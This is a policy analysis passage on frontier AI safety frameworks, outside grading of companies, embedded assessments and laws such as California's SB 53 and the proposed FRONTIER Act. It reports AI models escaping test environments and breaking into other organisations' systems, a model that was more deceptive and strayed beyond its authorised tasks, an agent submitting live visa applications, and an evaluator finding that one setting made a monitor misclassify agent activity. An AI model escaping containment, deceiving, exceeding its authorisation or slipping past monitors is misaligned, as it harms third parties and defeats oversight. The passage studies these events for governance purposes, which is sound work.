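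The most recent broad assessment is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI. For the summer edition, the institute's staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026, from public sources and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in six domains, which covered 37 indicators. The experts graded only the domains they knew well and decided how much each indicator should count. Anthropic got a C+, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company got better than a D+ for its plans to control systems that match or exceed human abilities.

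| Company | Framework text (Stelling and colleagues) | White House commitments (Wang, Huang and colleagues) | Overall grade, summer 2026 (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | did not sign | F |
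| Nvidia | 16% | 50% | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% | not graded |
| Mistral | no framework | did not sign | F |

Anthropic and OpenAI hold the top two places in every column. That is some evidence that they take safety more seriously than the others, but all three assessments depend heavily on what companies publish, so a company that publishes more will tend to do better. The last column also isn't fully independent of the first, since the institute used SaferAI's indicators and evidence to grade safety frameworks.

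Expert grading makes sense for questions that no checklist can settle, such as whether a company's plan for controlling a very capable model is credible. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the reviewers disagreed. It also can't verify what companies report and has to assume that official statements are true. Some indicators have little to do with whether a company keeps its word, such as whether it answered the institute's own survey or endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it would be safe.

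Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long pushed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share that concern. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can build in the safety controls they need. That complaint is reasonable when applied to safeguards on a released model, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul.

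The reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached dangerous levels. Anthropic's reversal got the most attention.

### When a rule gets in the way of a release

Averages can hide cases where a commitment is hard to keep. One came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classed as "High" in cybersecurity. According to critics, OpenAI's framework required safeguards against misalignment at that level, in case the model used its hacking skills for aims of its own. Gallagher reports that OpenAI announced the "associated safeguards" in the introduction to its safety report, then acknowledged on page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

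OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods. It said it had no robust way to evaluate that ability. Two critics, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the passage clear. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, the safeguards would depend on an ability it can't reliably detect, so they might not apply when they're needed. No independent body could settle the argument before OpenAI released the model.

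The clearest apparent breach is xAI's. In August 2025 the company published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on an honesty test. A week later it released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI replied that the rule didn't apply to a model designed for coding. Gallagher counters that lying is arguably more dangerous in a model that acts as an agent.

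It is less clear whether Google kept its commitments. Its framework calls for new evaluations when an update makes a model materially better. In February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said that its existing evaluations covered the release, then said that it had done additional ones and found the model safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on the newer model, which seems plausible but is an inference from the timing.

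In other cases, developers have acted as a safety framework should lead them to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, notes that during 2025 several developers found warning signs in new models, or couldn't rule out that further testing would show a model had crossed a threshold. They added stronger safeguards as a precaution, without waiting for proof.

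The costliest known example is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to release in October 2026 before halting its rollout in September. According to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI has since said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

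A company that gives up a planned release because of its own tests is doing more than writing reassuring documents, but it is unclear whether the framework forced the decision. OpenAI released another model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, November 2026), so the halt probably delayed it by weeks. A year-long pause while rivals kept releasing models would be a much harder test.

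### What embedded assessors can and can't verify

Until recently, outside reviewers mostly tested models remotely or read what a company chose to show them. In 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR reviewed one section of Anthropic's February risk report. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026), it had access to five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this access still can't inspect the system directly to check whether the company's description is true.

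Embedded assessors can come much closer to doing that. They are independent evaluators who have roughly an employee's access to internal systems, staff and documents, and they usually work in the company's offices. Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already work this way. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams et al., 2026) describes the first trials. In March 2026, one METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. METR found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an agent's activity, so monitoring would probably miss it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

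The second trial followed an incident in July, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Staff from METR and another research group, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material to review that they had to hand substantial parts of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

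Anthropic and OpenAI later made longer arrangements with outside evaluators. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR staff now have employee-like access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication delays. Both companies' arrangements give evaluators much more independence than any of the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored had promised.

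If a company promises to monitor its internal agents, an embedded assessor can check whether the monitors cover the agents doing consequential work, whether they catch planted bad behaviour and whether anyone reads the alerts. The assessor can also try to get an agent past its restrictions, test a model for deception at several stages of its development and compare managers' accounts with engineers'. An embedded assessor might have noticed sooner that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for contractors, if the agreed scope included classifiers.

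A few assessors can find that a control has failed, but they can't show that it never fails. They also can't settle whether a threshold is set at the right level, because that depends on how much risk society should accept. They see little of what happens after a model leaves the company. An assessor at the AI company in the loan example would learn nothing about how the software firm had trimmed applicants' documents or where the bank had set its cut-off.

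The public, in turn, depends on what assessors are allowed to publish. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous assessment and detailed reports at least every quarter, with the evaluator stating whether any redaction affects the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes such a statement about a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues also mention an optional clause that lets a company withdraw before the findings are published. Such a clause would be a bad idea, because the public might then see only the reports that companies were happy with.

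Charnock and colleagues want assessors to report serious findings to a senior safety employee, then to the board or a similar body and, as the practice matures, to government if the company doesn't act. The assessor has no power to stop the release, so the company or a government would have to do it. As long as the arrangement is voluntary, companies that allow these assessments also face legal and reputational risks that other companies avoid.

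### Whether harm becomes less likely

Even if assessors confirmed that a company followed every line of a demanding framework, someone would still have to compare the harm that occurred with the harm that would have occurred without the framework to know whether it made people safer.

Comparing companies that have frameworks with companies that don't would not reliably show whether frameworks reduce harm. The companies with frameworks include those with the most capable models, which probably attract more misuse and more scrutiny, so frameworks might appear to cause harm. These companies also tend to have more money for safety, which could make frameworks look more effective than they are. Comparing a single company before and after it adopted a framework is no better, because its models were becoming more capable at the same time, and harm could rise even if the framework prevented a good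 deal of it.

A better design would take advantage of companies adopting frameworks at different times, and check whether each company's record improved relative to its rivals' after adoption. This would require every company to count incidents and near misses in the same way, starting before adoption, and no such count exists. Companies mostly decide for themselves what to disclose, and one that has just adopted a framework may find more problems because it is looking harder.

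Frameworks mainly target catastrophes that have not happened. If there were no AI-assisted pandemics before the frameworks and none since, researchers cannot tell from the count whether the frameworks helped. They would have to measure something that comes before a catastrophe, such as how much a model helps a novice, how often attackers get past its safeguards or how long a serious fault goes unnoticed. For example, they could give the same attackers two copies of a model, one with the safeguards that a threshold triggers and one without.

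That experiment would show whether the safeguards work. Bengio and colleagues report that attacks designed to get around safeguards succeed less often than they used to, though still fairly often. But a company might have installed the same safeguards without any framework, to protect its reputation or avoid lawsuits. The best evidence of whether the framework made the difference would be decision records showing what the company planned to do before a test, what the framework required and what the company did afterwards. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra would make a good case study if OpenAI released such records.

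Charnock and colleagues list incidents from summer 2026 in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got into other organisations' systems. All three companies had frameworks, so having one is clearly not enough to prevent this kind of failure. Frameworks may still make a difference, since nobody knows how many failures there would have been without them. All these break-ins happened during the companies' own testing, mostly in tests of hacking skills, which many frameworks call for. Such tests can create some of the danger they are meant to detect if the test environment isn't properly isolated.

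Broader research on governance doesn't supply the missing evidence. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six arrangements for overseeing AI and rated the voluntary commitments of frontier developers "failing" on accountability and American regulation of medical devices "strong". Rost made all the ratings alone and acknowledges that six cases can't establish causes. The most capable models in the sample also have the weakest oversight, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the technology from the effect of the rules. Accountability also isn't the same as safety, though it probably contributes to it.

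The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the effectiveness of frameworks "is uncertain". Bengio and colleagues call them the most detailed form of voluntary risk management in use, but found few outside checks of compliance and no standardised external audits. They also found too little evidence on how far companies keep their commitments and what stops them from doing so. The report was published in February 2026, before the first embedded assessment. The new assessors should improve the evidence on compliance, but nobody has yet produced a good estimate of the frameworks' effect on harm.

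Wang, Huang and colleagues note that there is also little evidence on how mandatory AI policies perform, because most of them are so new. The uncertainty about voluntary frameworks therefore doesn't by itself favour binding rules. A log of near misses and of releases that a framework delayed or changed would be much more useful evidence for the later rules that India's committee has in mind than another round of published policies, especially if companies start keeping it before the law changes.

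## How have voluntary commitments been turned into law?

Lawmakers who want binding rules for frontier developers have mostly built on the safety frameworks that companies already had. Under the American laws passed so far, large developers must publish a framework and follow it, but they write most of it themselves. California was the first state to pass such a law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). It has been in force for almost a year, so there is some evidence of how well the approach works.

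### How California's SB 53 works

California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely if it exceeded certain risk thresholds, and would also have placed duties on operators of large computing clusters. The shutdown rule was among the most controversial parts, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier AI by the Washington think tank CSIS. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and asked a group of experts to report on what to do instead.

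The experts' report came out in June 2025. Scott Wiener, the state senator behind both bills, then expanded SB 53 to follow its "trust, but verify" approach, as his office's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* explains. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It works like this:

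1. A large developer writes a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, such as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage.
2. The developer must "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" the framework, in the words of the bill summary on CalMatters, a news organisation that tracks Californian legislation.
3. It also publishes transparency reports and gives the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.
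4. If a "critical safety incident" occurs, the developer reports it to the same office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
5. If the developer breaks these rules, the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* gives failing to publish a framework and failing to report an incident as examples. Employees can sue if the company retaliates against them for raising concerns.

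The law also prohibits false or misleading statements, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The requirement that developers "implement" their frameworks is the most important, because it turns their own promises into legal duties. In August 2025, before the law took effect, xAI released a coding model that failed the company's published honesty test. The Attorney General can now take a large developer to court for breaking a rule in its framework. A month after the law took effect, a dispute began between OpenAI and its critics over which safeguards OpenAI's framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. A court could in principle settle such a dispute, though probably long after the model's release.

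Lawmakers weakened the bill before passing it. According to the California Legislature's analysis, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and added the good-faith exception. They also narrowed some categories of critical safety incident to those that result in harm. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the tech industry. A single maximum fine is less than 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company large enough to have the full duties, so bad publicity may deter these companies more than the fine.

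### The reasoning behind "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, argues that governments face an "evidence dilemma" in regulating AI. They may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait. Under SB 53, companies design the safeguards, because they have much of the relevant expertise, and disclose the evidence behind them. Public bodies check the companies' claims, and lawmakers use the resulting evidence to write better rules.

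India's committee reasons in much the same way, but the Indian guidelines mostly encourage large developers to publish and report, while California requires them to.

SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on checking what they do. In July 2025, the bill's sponsors added a requirement that developers hire an outside evaluator, but the final text omits it. CSIS notes that developers now only have to disclose whether they used one. The Office of Emergency Services receives risk summaries and incident reports, but developers write both. Unless a whistleblower comes forward or the Attorney General investigates, the state may have no independent way to find out that a developer isn't following its framework.

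Singer and colleagues also want California to build up its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure that the government learns enough about serious incidents. One of them now works at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic, so the group is well informed but not entirely independent.

### The first year

The law's clearest test came in July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Californian officials said the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. This was probably because of the narrowed definition of a critical safety incident, since the break-in isn't known to have physically hurt anyone. Wiener considers the gap a mistake, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*.

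This is a serious flaw in a law whose main purpose is to produce evidence, because lawmakers can learn a great deal from near misses. Aviation regulators, for example, investigate when two planes come too close, even if they don't crash. GovAI points out that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the AI companies and the companies whose systems the agents had entered.

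In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law the company had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). It wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The request may have reflected OpenAI's urgent need to look responsible, but a company that expects to spend more on safety also has a good reason to want its competitors to do the same, and a law is the most reliable way to make them.

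In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new AI safety plans and revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

### New York, Illinois and the EU

Newsom called SB 53 a blueprint for other states when he signed it (Future of Privacy Forum, *California's SB 53*). New York and Illinois have since approved similar laws. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and Illinois had approved SB 315 by June 2026. The EU took a different route, but many of the resulting duties are alike. The table draws mainly on CSIS's comparison.

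| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Safety chapter of the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outside evaluation** | optional, but developers must disclose whether they used it | as in California | mandatory | required, with two exceptions |
| **Deadline for reporting incidents** | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | as in California | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
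| **Whistleblower protection** | yes | no | yes | yes, mainly through a separate EU directive |
| **Status** | in force since January 2026 | due to take effect in January 2027 | approved by June 2026 | voluntary, but supports binding duties |

New York's main addition is a shorter reporting deadline. Developers have three days to report most incidents, compared with 15 in California. Early versions of the RAISE Act also included mandatory outside evaluation and whistleblower protection, but lawmakers removed both. CSIS calls the loss of whistleblower protection a missed opportunity, since it costs little and can reveal problems early. That seems right, especially because New York doesn't require outside evaluation.

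Illinois's law requires developers to have an outside evaluation and places duties on the evaluators. The lack of an outside evaluation requirement is the largest gap in California's law. The same requirement failed to pass in California and New York, so Illinois's experience should show whether it is as burdensome as opponents feared.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate the models, assess and reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. Under Article 113 of the Act, these duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

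The Act gives little detail on how to carry out those duties. That detail is in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models, which companies can choose to sign. A company that doesn't sign still has the duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. California's law, by contrast, requires a company to follow the method it has written down but sets few requirements for how good that method must be.

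Signatories of the European code must use outside evaluators unless their model is similar to one already considered safe enough or they can't find suitable experts. Companies objected that this requirement went beyond the Act. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the code's working group on technical risk mitigation, has insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework". The exception for companies that can't find suitable experts might matter a lot while qualified evaluators are scarce.

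The code also covers large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, which the state laws leave out. It gives companies two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, rights, property or the environment. GovAI reports that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, which fell below California's threshold. But the European rules don't require an independent investigation, so a regulator could still have to rely on the company's explanation of what went wrong.

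CSIS found four measures in all nine sets of rules: having a framework, publishing it, assessing risks and reducing them. It also found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that matched what companies already did had become law. A government that wants to pass a law quickly would do well to start with existing practice. The danger is that lawmakers will ask for no more than companies already do.

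### Washington's mixture

Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Besides the September accord, the Trump administration relies on voluntary testing, instructions to companies and occasional use of older powers. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates models, also has testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CSIS.

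On 12 June, however, the government used export controls to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice. This may be worse for companies than an openly binding rule. They can read a statute in advance and challenge decisions made under it, but a voluntary arrangement is much harder to plan around when officials can suddenly use a different law.

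Incident reporting is similarly unclear. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through a live State Department website after a practice form failed to load. The White House's AI task force responded that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, as Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*. The task force then put a Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents.

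The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would replace much of this with a federal version of the California approach. A bipartisan group led by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July 2026, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) shows that the bill would go well beyond SB 53:

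- **Minimum contents.** A new official in the Commerce Department would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks.
- **Annual audits.** An outside auditor would check whether each large developer had followed its framework, and the developer would publish a redacted report.
- **Licensed verifiers.** The very largest developers would also have to hire a government-licensed organisation to judge whether their safeguards were good enough. It would have access to unredacted records at any time.
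- **Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development, release or internal use if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final order after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding.

Most breaches would carry a penalty of up to $1 million per violation per day, rising to $10 million per day for breaking an emergency order. The bill would also count loss of control of a model as a critical safety incident even if no one was harmed, so the Hugging Face break-in might have qualified.

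In return, the bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on frontier developers in the areas it covers. The sponsors name the laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. States could still regulate how deployers and users apply AI, and could enforce some of the federal duties. One set of rules would save companies work, but it would also end the state experiments with regulation from which Congress took most of the bill's ideas. If the federal rules proved weak, California could no longer strengthen its own.

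Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said in a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte that the bill focuses on a handful of companies and spares start-ups. Other proposals would give the government a larger role. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would require the most powerful models to be tested at the Department of Energy before reaching the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. An American policy proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), recommends a government scale of AI hazard levels, modelled on those for nuclear facilities and biology laboratories. Each level would have its own required safeguards, and independent examiners would work inside the companies.

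Some companies now want mandatory testing too. In *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published in December, Microsoft calls for mandatory government tests of the most advanced models before release, alongside internal evaluation and assessment by qualified third parties.

### Australia and Britain

On 10 November 2026, Australia's government announced a plan to impose binding duties on frontier AI companies operating in the country, prompted by an OpenAI agent's breach of a Medicare data portal. The companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, and quickly report incidents to the government. A new regulator could impose significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). Companies would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety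 frameworks, as White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*.

The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of AI cyber breaches. One was to consider mandatory reporting of misaligned behaviour, and another raised the possibility of criminal penalties for the worst breaches of the rules. Australia would require published frameworks, as California does, and also the outside evaluation that California dropped. This is still a plan, and the government has not set a date to introduce the legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026).

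Britain has one of the best-known public bodies for testing AI, the AI Security Institute, but no law on frontier AI safety. The institute depends on companies' cooperation. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warns that this doesn't guarantee access to models before release, or action when the institute and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee lists ten gaps:

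1. no definitions of acceptable harms and risk thresholds
2. no statutory power to get access to models
3. no independent verification of companies' safety claims
4. too little control over training, containment and the internal use of models before release
5. no requirement to produce evidence of safety before release
6. no mandatory incident reporting
7. no power to restrict or halt deployment
8. weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
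9. inadequate liability and redress
10. too little protection for whistleblowers

The list is useful for testing other countries' laws. SB 53 directly addresses incident reporting and whistleblowers, and its confidential summaries give the state some information about internal use. But the law gives officials no power to demand access to a model or stop a release. The FRONTIER Act would add independent verification and a limited power to stop, but it wouldn't generally require a company to satisfy the government before releasing a model.

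The committee thinks no single approach will be enough. One of the five it proposes is a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. This would differ greatly from California's SB 53, because a company that faithfully followed a poor framework might comply with SB 53 and still breach the duty. The duty would leave the company free to choose its methods, but would make it harder to know in advance whether it had done enough.

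The British government has not yet committed to a bill. In September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee that Liam Byrne chairs that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026). On 30 November, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles: human control, transparency with rapid incident reports, independent verification, and using AI for good (Byrne, 2026). In the same exchange, Byrne complained to Burnham that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence (Byrne, 2026). Burnham described the principles as the start of a conversation ahead of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. Britain may need other countries' help because American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models.

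### Should companies write the rules that bind them?

Frontier model developers usually know more about their models than officials do, and they can change a framework much faster than a legislature can change a statute, as Anthropic's frequent revisions to its framework show. Technical details in a statute can go out of date before the statute takes effect. For example, an early version of New York's law covered some models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Lawmakers removed the reference to distillation, and CSIS suggests they probably realised that developers might make small, dangerous models in other ways.

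But acting quickly is only useful if the company does the right things. Most existing frameworks commit companies to little, and a law that requires companies to follow them makes weak commitments binding without strengthening them. It also favors the company that promises least. A developer that commits to halting work at a precise threshold could face a penalty for failing to halt, while one that promises to "consider appropriate measures" could do almost anything without breaking its commitment.

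Companies can also drop a promise before it becomes inconvenient. Anthropic gave up its unilateral commitment to pause in February 2026, when SB 53 was already in force. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act (2026) allow a developer to make a major change to its framework, including one that weakens it, as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days. This requirement is sensible because it should make it harder to weaken a framework quietly, and Zhu found that companies often failed to mention the changes they had made.

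It is too early to say whether binding laws make companies write vaguer promises. Companies have an obvious incentive to do so, and OpenAI defended itself in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute by saying its wording was ambiguous. But companies were already weakening their frameworks before SB 53 took effect, and Anthropic blamed competition for its change. Researchers could learn more by comparing revisions made before and after January 2026, and by checking whether developers not covered by the law changed their wording less.

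Requiring minimum contents for frameworks is the best answer to most of these objections. If every large developer had to state measurable thresholds, test for them in a specified way and name the safeguards that follow, none could reduce its obligations by writing less. Competitors would have to meet the same minimum, which would ease the pressure that Anthropic described. Regulators could draw on existing frameworks. Stelling and colleagues calculate that a framework combining the best existing provisions would score almost three times as high as the median one. Companies could still exceed the minimum and revise the rest of their frameworks as they learned more. Some that would otherwise have done more might do only what was required, so regulators would have to keep raising the minimum. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department review its requirements at least once a year.

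Outside audits help establish whether a company does what its framework requires. But an auditor who checks only compliance would pass a company that had carefully followed a bad framework, so the FRONTIER Act has licensed verifiers judge whether the safeguards themselves are adequate. Their test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the size and likelihood of both. Nobody has a reliable way to estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe. A developer could also justify a great deal of risk by saying it expects its model to cure diseases. Verifiers could answer a narrower question much more reliably, such as whether skilled attackers can get past the safeguards.

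The developer would also choose its verifier, which creates an incentive to hire a lenient one. The bill tries to counter this with rules on conflicts of interest and an annual report by Congress's audit office on the verifiers' independence. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. It could keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to carry out, which gives verifiers a strong reason to document the problems they find.

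Better frameworks and stricter audits would not widen the scope of these state laws, which adopted the frameworks' focus on catastrophes and developers. If the assistant in the loan example wrongly rejected applicants with seasonal incomes, SB 53 would not require the AI company, the software firm or the bank to look for the fault.

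## What do regulators need to know about the value chain?

To write a rule requiring someone to look for the fault in the loan assistant, a regulator would have to know which company could notice the fault, which could fix it, and how many other banks use the same product. India's committee thinks regulators don't yet understand the value chain well enough to write such a rule. Most of the missing facts are ordinary business records, but different companies hold them.

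### Six facts and who holds them

| Fact | Who holds it in the loan example | What a regulator could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies whom | each company, for its own suppliers and customers | find everyone a faulty model reaches |
| Which model version is in which product | the software firm, and sometimes the cloud host | work out which banks a faulty version affects |
| What each company changed | the company that made the change | trace a fault to someone who can correct it |
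| Where people use the product, and how much | the bank, for its own loans; the cloud host sees the volume but rarely the purpose | decide which uses need heavier duties |
| Who can monitor or withdraw the system | all of the companies, in their contracts and technical settings | avoid giving a duty to a company that can't carry it out |
| What has gone wrong | the applicant, the bank and the AI company, each in part | see whether existing duties work |

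Who can withdraw a model depends on how the software firm accesses it. If the firm rents access, the AI company or the cloud host can cut it off quickly, although that might also stop the assistant at every other bank that uses it. If the firm downloaded an open-weight model, nobody further up the chain can take it back. A regulator who doesn't know which arrangement applies might order a recall from a company that can't carry it out.

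Sometimes nobody knows the last fact in the table until someone compares many cases. An applicant with a seasonal income sees only their own rejection, which looks like any other. The pattern shows up only across many rejections, and the software firm might be better placed to find it than any single bank because it may serve dozens of banks.

Reed and colleagues want responsibility to depend on each actor's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. A regulator would need most of these facts to apply that test.

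### The accountability horizon

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) introduced the term "accountability horizon" for the limit on how far each actor can see along the chain. A company usually knows the firms it has contracts with but little about anyone beyond them. The bank knows the software firm and may know which AI company's model the firm uses, but it probably doesn't know who labelled the training data. The AI company sees the software firm as a customer account that sends requests, and may not know that the bank is involved.

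Contracts often determine what information one company can demand from another. A bank that buys software built on an AI company's model can insist on test results when it negotiates with the software firm. But the bank has no contract with the AI company, so it can get that company's results only if the software firm has secured the right to pass them on.

One example is the system prompt, a standing instruction that the model receives before the user types anything. *Position is Power* (2025) points out that each organisation in a chain can add its own prompt and can see only that one, even though the prompts combine to shape the answer. Suppose the AI company tells its model to be cautious about incomplete information, the software firm tells it to flag gaps in income, and the bank tells it to keep explanations short. Each instruction is reasonable, but together they might produce a curt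 rejection of a fruit picker who earns nothing in winter, and none of the three companies could see why.

The horizon is a problem for regulators too. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent research, most proposed rules on algorithmic accountability assume that somebody can control the system, and Cobbe and colleagues show that often no single organisation can. A regulator who questions only the bank may get an honest answer that leaves out most of the chain. It would then have to work backwards from supplier to supplier, and some of them may be in other countries. Cobbe and colleagues list cross-border chains among the main difficulties, along with the risk that companies will exploit differences between countries' rules.

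Regulators could collect every company's records and still miss faults that arise only when the parts work together. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) therefore calls for audits that cover both the components and the relationships between them. For the loan assistant, that would mean testing the finished product with realistic loan applications as well as reading the companies' records.

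### A map made from public documents

Some of the value chain is visible from public sources. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, introduces software that maps relationships between organisations using only such sources. The mapping started with 36 developers of large models, including OpenAI, Alibaba, Mistral and India's Krutrim. The software searched Google month by month from November 2022 for each developer's name with words such as "partnership", "acquisition" and "licensing". A language model then read each page twice and recorded who had a relationship with whom, its type and direction, and whether it was proposed, established or ended.

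More than 13,000 documents mentioned about 9,700 actors. Excluding those that rarely appeared left 4,520 actors with 37,472 ties between them. A tie is counted once for each month in which a document reports it. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had the most connections. Among companies, the best-connected 10% accounted for about 80% of all ties.

The method partly explains that concentration, because the search began with large developers and counted reported relationships rather than money or use. But if the pattern is even roughly right, a regulator might learn more about the chain by asking a few developers and cloud hosts for their customer lists than by surveying thousands of deployers, though this would miss deployers that downloaded open-weight models.

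The map also contains links that a customer could easily overlook. It records that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, got access to OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and that IBM rents models from OpenAI when its clients' applications need a larger one. A bank that bought an application from IBM could therefore depend on OpenAI without ever dealing with it.

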